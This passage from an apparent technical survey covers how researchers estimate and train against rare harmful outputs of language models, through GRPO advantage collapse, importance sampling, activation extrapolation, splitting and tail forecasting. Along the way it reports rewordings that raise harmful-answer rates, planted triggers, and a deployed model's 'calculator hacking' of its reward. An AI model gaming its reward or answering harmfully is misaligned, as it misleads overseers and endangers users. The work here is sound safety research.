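where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If all the answers score the same, every numerator is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this failure does not show up in standard diagnostics, since loss and accuracy look stable. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a direct measure: the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group.

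GRPO assigns a bad answer a large negative advantage when one is sampled. In a group of 16 with one reward of 0 and fifteen of 1, the bad answer's advantage is −3.9 and each good answer's is 0.26. These values don't depend on p, the probability of sampling a bad answer, but at p = 0.00001 only one group in 6,250 contains a bad answer.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several of the many proposed remedies. DAPO, a 2025 method, samples again to replace groups whose rewards are identical. GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. RL-ZVP builds advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token, so they can be nonzero even when all rewards are equal. *EmoGavel* (2026) adds the correct answer to groups where every answer is wrong.

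*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) addresses groups in which every answer is correct by adding k artificial samples with a reward of 0. With G correct answers, each of them then has an advantage of

A = √(k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k))).

For G = 8, the advantage is 0.33 with one artificial sample and 0.97 with eight. The paper warns that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

Most of these methods are designed to make training on mathematics and similar tasks more efficient, and they would do little about a rare harmful answer. In the two-answer model, a good answer with an advantage of 0.33 changes the bad answer's logit in proportion to 0.33 × p, which is still tiny. Skipping uninformative prompts could make the problem worse, because a prompt with one harmful answer in 100,000 looks uninformative almost every time. RE-GRPO, another method in the review, keeps a pool of hard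 negative cases. This is closer to what safety training needs, but someone has to find the harmful cases first.

It is also uncertain how much harm the zero advantages do. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems it answered wrongly on every attempt. A weaker model would fail more problems anyway, so the correlation does not show that the missing gradient caused the poor performance.

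### Too rare to matter, or rare only in training

A vanishing gradient is not always a safety failure. Consider two models that each give a harmful answer to one training prompt in 100,000 on average:

- Model A gives a harmful answer with a probability of 0.00001 on every prompt.
- Model B gives a harmful answer half the time on one kind of prompt, which makes up one training prompt in 50,000, and never on any other.

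If the harm is minor, model A's failures may be too rare to matter. (They do matter if the behaviour must never happen, since a million prompts a day would produce about ten failures.) If the special kind of prompt makes up 1% of prompts after release, model A's failure rate stays the same, but model B's rises to one in 200. Only model B has a safety failure that training missed. A planted trigger is an extreme example of this kind of failure.

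Model B is also easier to fix once somebody finds the right prompts. On those prompts p is 0.5, where the slope p(1 − p) is largest, so reinforcement learning would work well if training included enough of them.

Real models can behave like model B. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. The table gives the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

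| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat. But when the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear after fewer samples.

A behaviour can also become more common because the model's surroundings change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model writing the next reply. Most predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for "calculator hacking", an unintended way of earning reward, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. They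 attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to a change in what users asked. Even a perfect simulation would have had trouble detecting new behaviours much rarer than its threshold of about 3 in 100,000.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling usually gives an estimate of zero for any probability far below one divided by the number of samples. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from a distribution q in which the behaviour is more common, then correcting for the change:

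P(behaviour) = E_{x∼q}[(p(x) / q(x)) × 1(behaviour on x)].

Suppose one word causes the behaviour and appears in one prompt in 100,000. An evaluator puts the word in half of the test prompts and gives each failure a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. About 500 of 1,000 tests fail, so the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate. But the evaluator has to know which prompts to make more common, because the estimate is zero if no test prompt contains the word.

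In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two versions on language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random prompt makes a given token the model's top prediction. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and they measured these with 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of prompt. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

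Both versions use gradients to find inputs. The first calculates which tokens should raise the target's logit and samples them more often, treating each position independently. The second takes a random walk through prompts, using gradients to choose token swaps much as GCG does. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Both have to find prompts that produce the target, so they can fail for the same reasons as other gradient searches over text.

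Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to answers instead of prompts. They use a steering vector to make harmful answers more common, sample from the steered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model. The method uses no gradient search. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

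The method requires access to the weights and a reliable judge of harm, and it can underestimate the probability of a kind of harmful answer that the steered model rarely gives. When the researchers checked its accuracy, they left out questions that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 plain samples, so the check doesn't test estimates as small as one in ten million, like those in the table of rewordings.

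### Activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate rare outputs without finding any input that produces them. Their main method, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activations just before the logits.
2. Split each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the prompts.
3. Combine the first part of every activation with the second part of every other, which gives n² artificial activations.
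4. Count how many of these would make the target token the top prediction.

Suppose the target appears only if both parts are unusually large, and each is large in one prompt in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 prompts would probably contain no case where both are large, but combining every first part with every second part would give the correct estimate of one in a million. With 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If one part is never large when the other is, the true probability is zero and the estimate is too high.

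In the experiments, both versions of importance sampling did better than this method. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was barely better than guessing a constant. But importance sampling is not always the better choice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

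The ranking also depends on how researchers score the estimates. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave exactly zero, with no sign that it had failed, while quadratic logit decomposition usually gave estimates that were too high.

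They propose a method based on splitting, which expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of the samples pass a first level, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six levels, the probability is one in a million. At each level, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target and creates variations of them. It uses gradients only to keep these variations realistic, not to search for prompts. It was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition in most comparisons that treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but less accurate when underestimates carried a much larger penalty. Its worst underestimates occurred where its assumptions about the activations were wrong.

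Splitting can also work without access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often prompts make a model write far too much, with as few as 200 evaluations, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts are strings of tokens chosen through another model's embeddings, so the estimated probabilities can be used to compare models but not to predict rates in real use. Splitting also depends on a score that rises gradually, as length does, unlike the output of the three-token trigger unit described earlier.

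An accurate estimate could also help with training. In the two-answer model, the slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the bad answer is rare. Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower its estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from prompts that produce the output. With activation extrapolation, the training could work even when nobody can find such a prompt.

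### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt can have a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has not yet done so. They measure this chance, p, for each prompt in a test set and use the highest values to forecast what will happen with many more prompts:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
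2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

A straight line here means log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The table gives an invented example with a factor of 1.5.

| Number of prompts | log₁₀ p | Highest probability |
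|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 0.017 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method doesn't search for prompts or need gradients.

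The forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it does not cover users who change their approach to get around the model's safeguards. It depends on only ten scores, which vary between test sets. The researchers checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, far short of the billions of prompts that a popular model receives.

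Even with the same distribution, the test set may be too small to include an important kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 later prompts would include about ten. The fitted line would then describe only the other prompts, as it would for model B. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. Forecasts of the highest probability were too low for all eleven models they tested.

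They propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part for making the forecast and a large part for checking it, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must not reveal a password, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that has to avoid traps on a grid. The gradients are used to change the weights, not to search for inputs, so the training can correct only for kinds of input already in the set.
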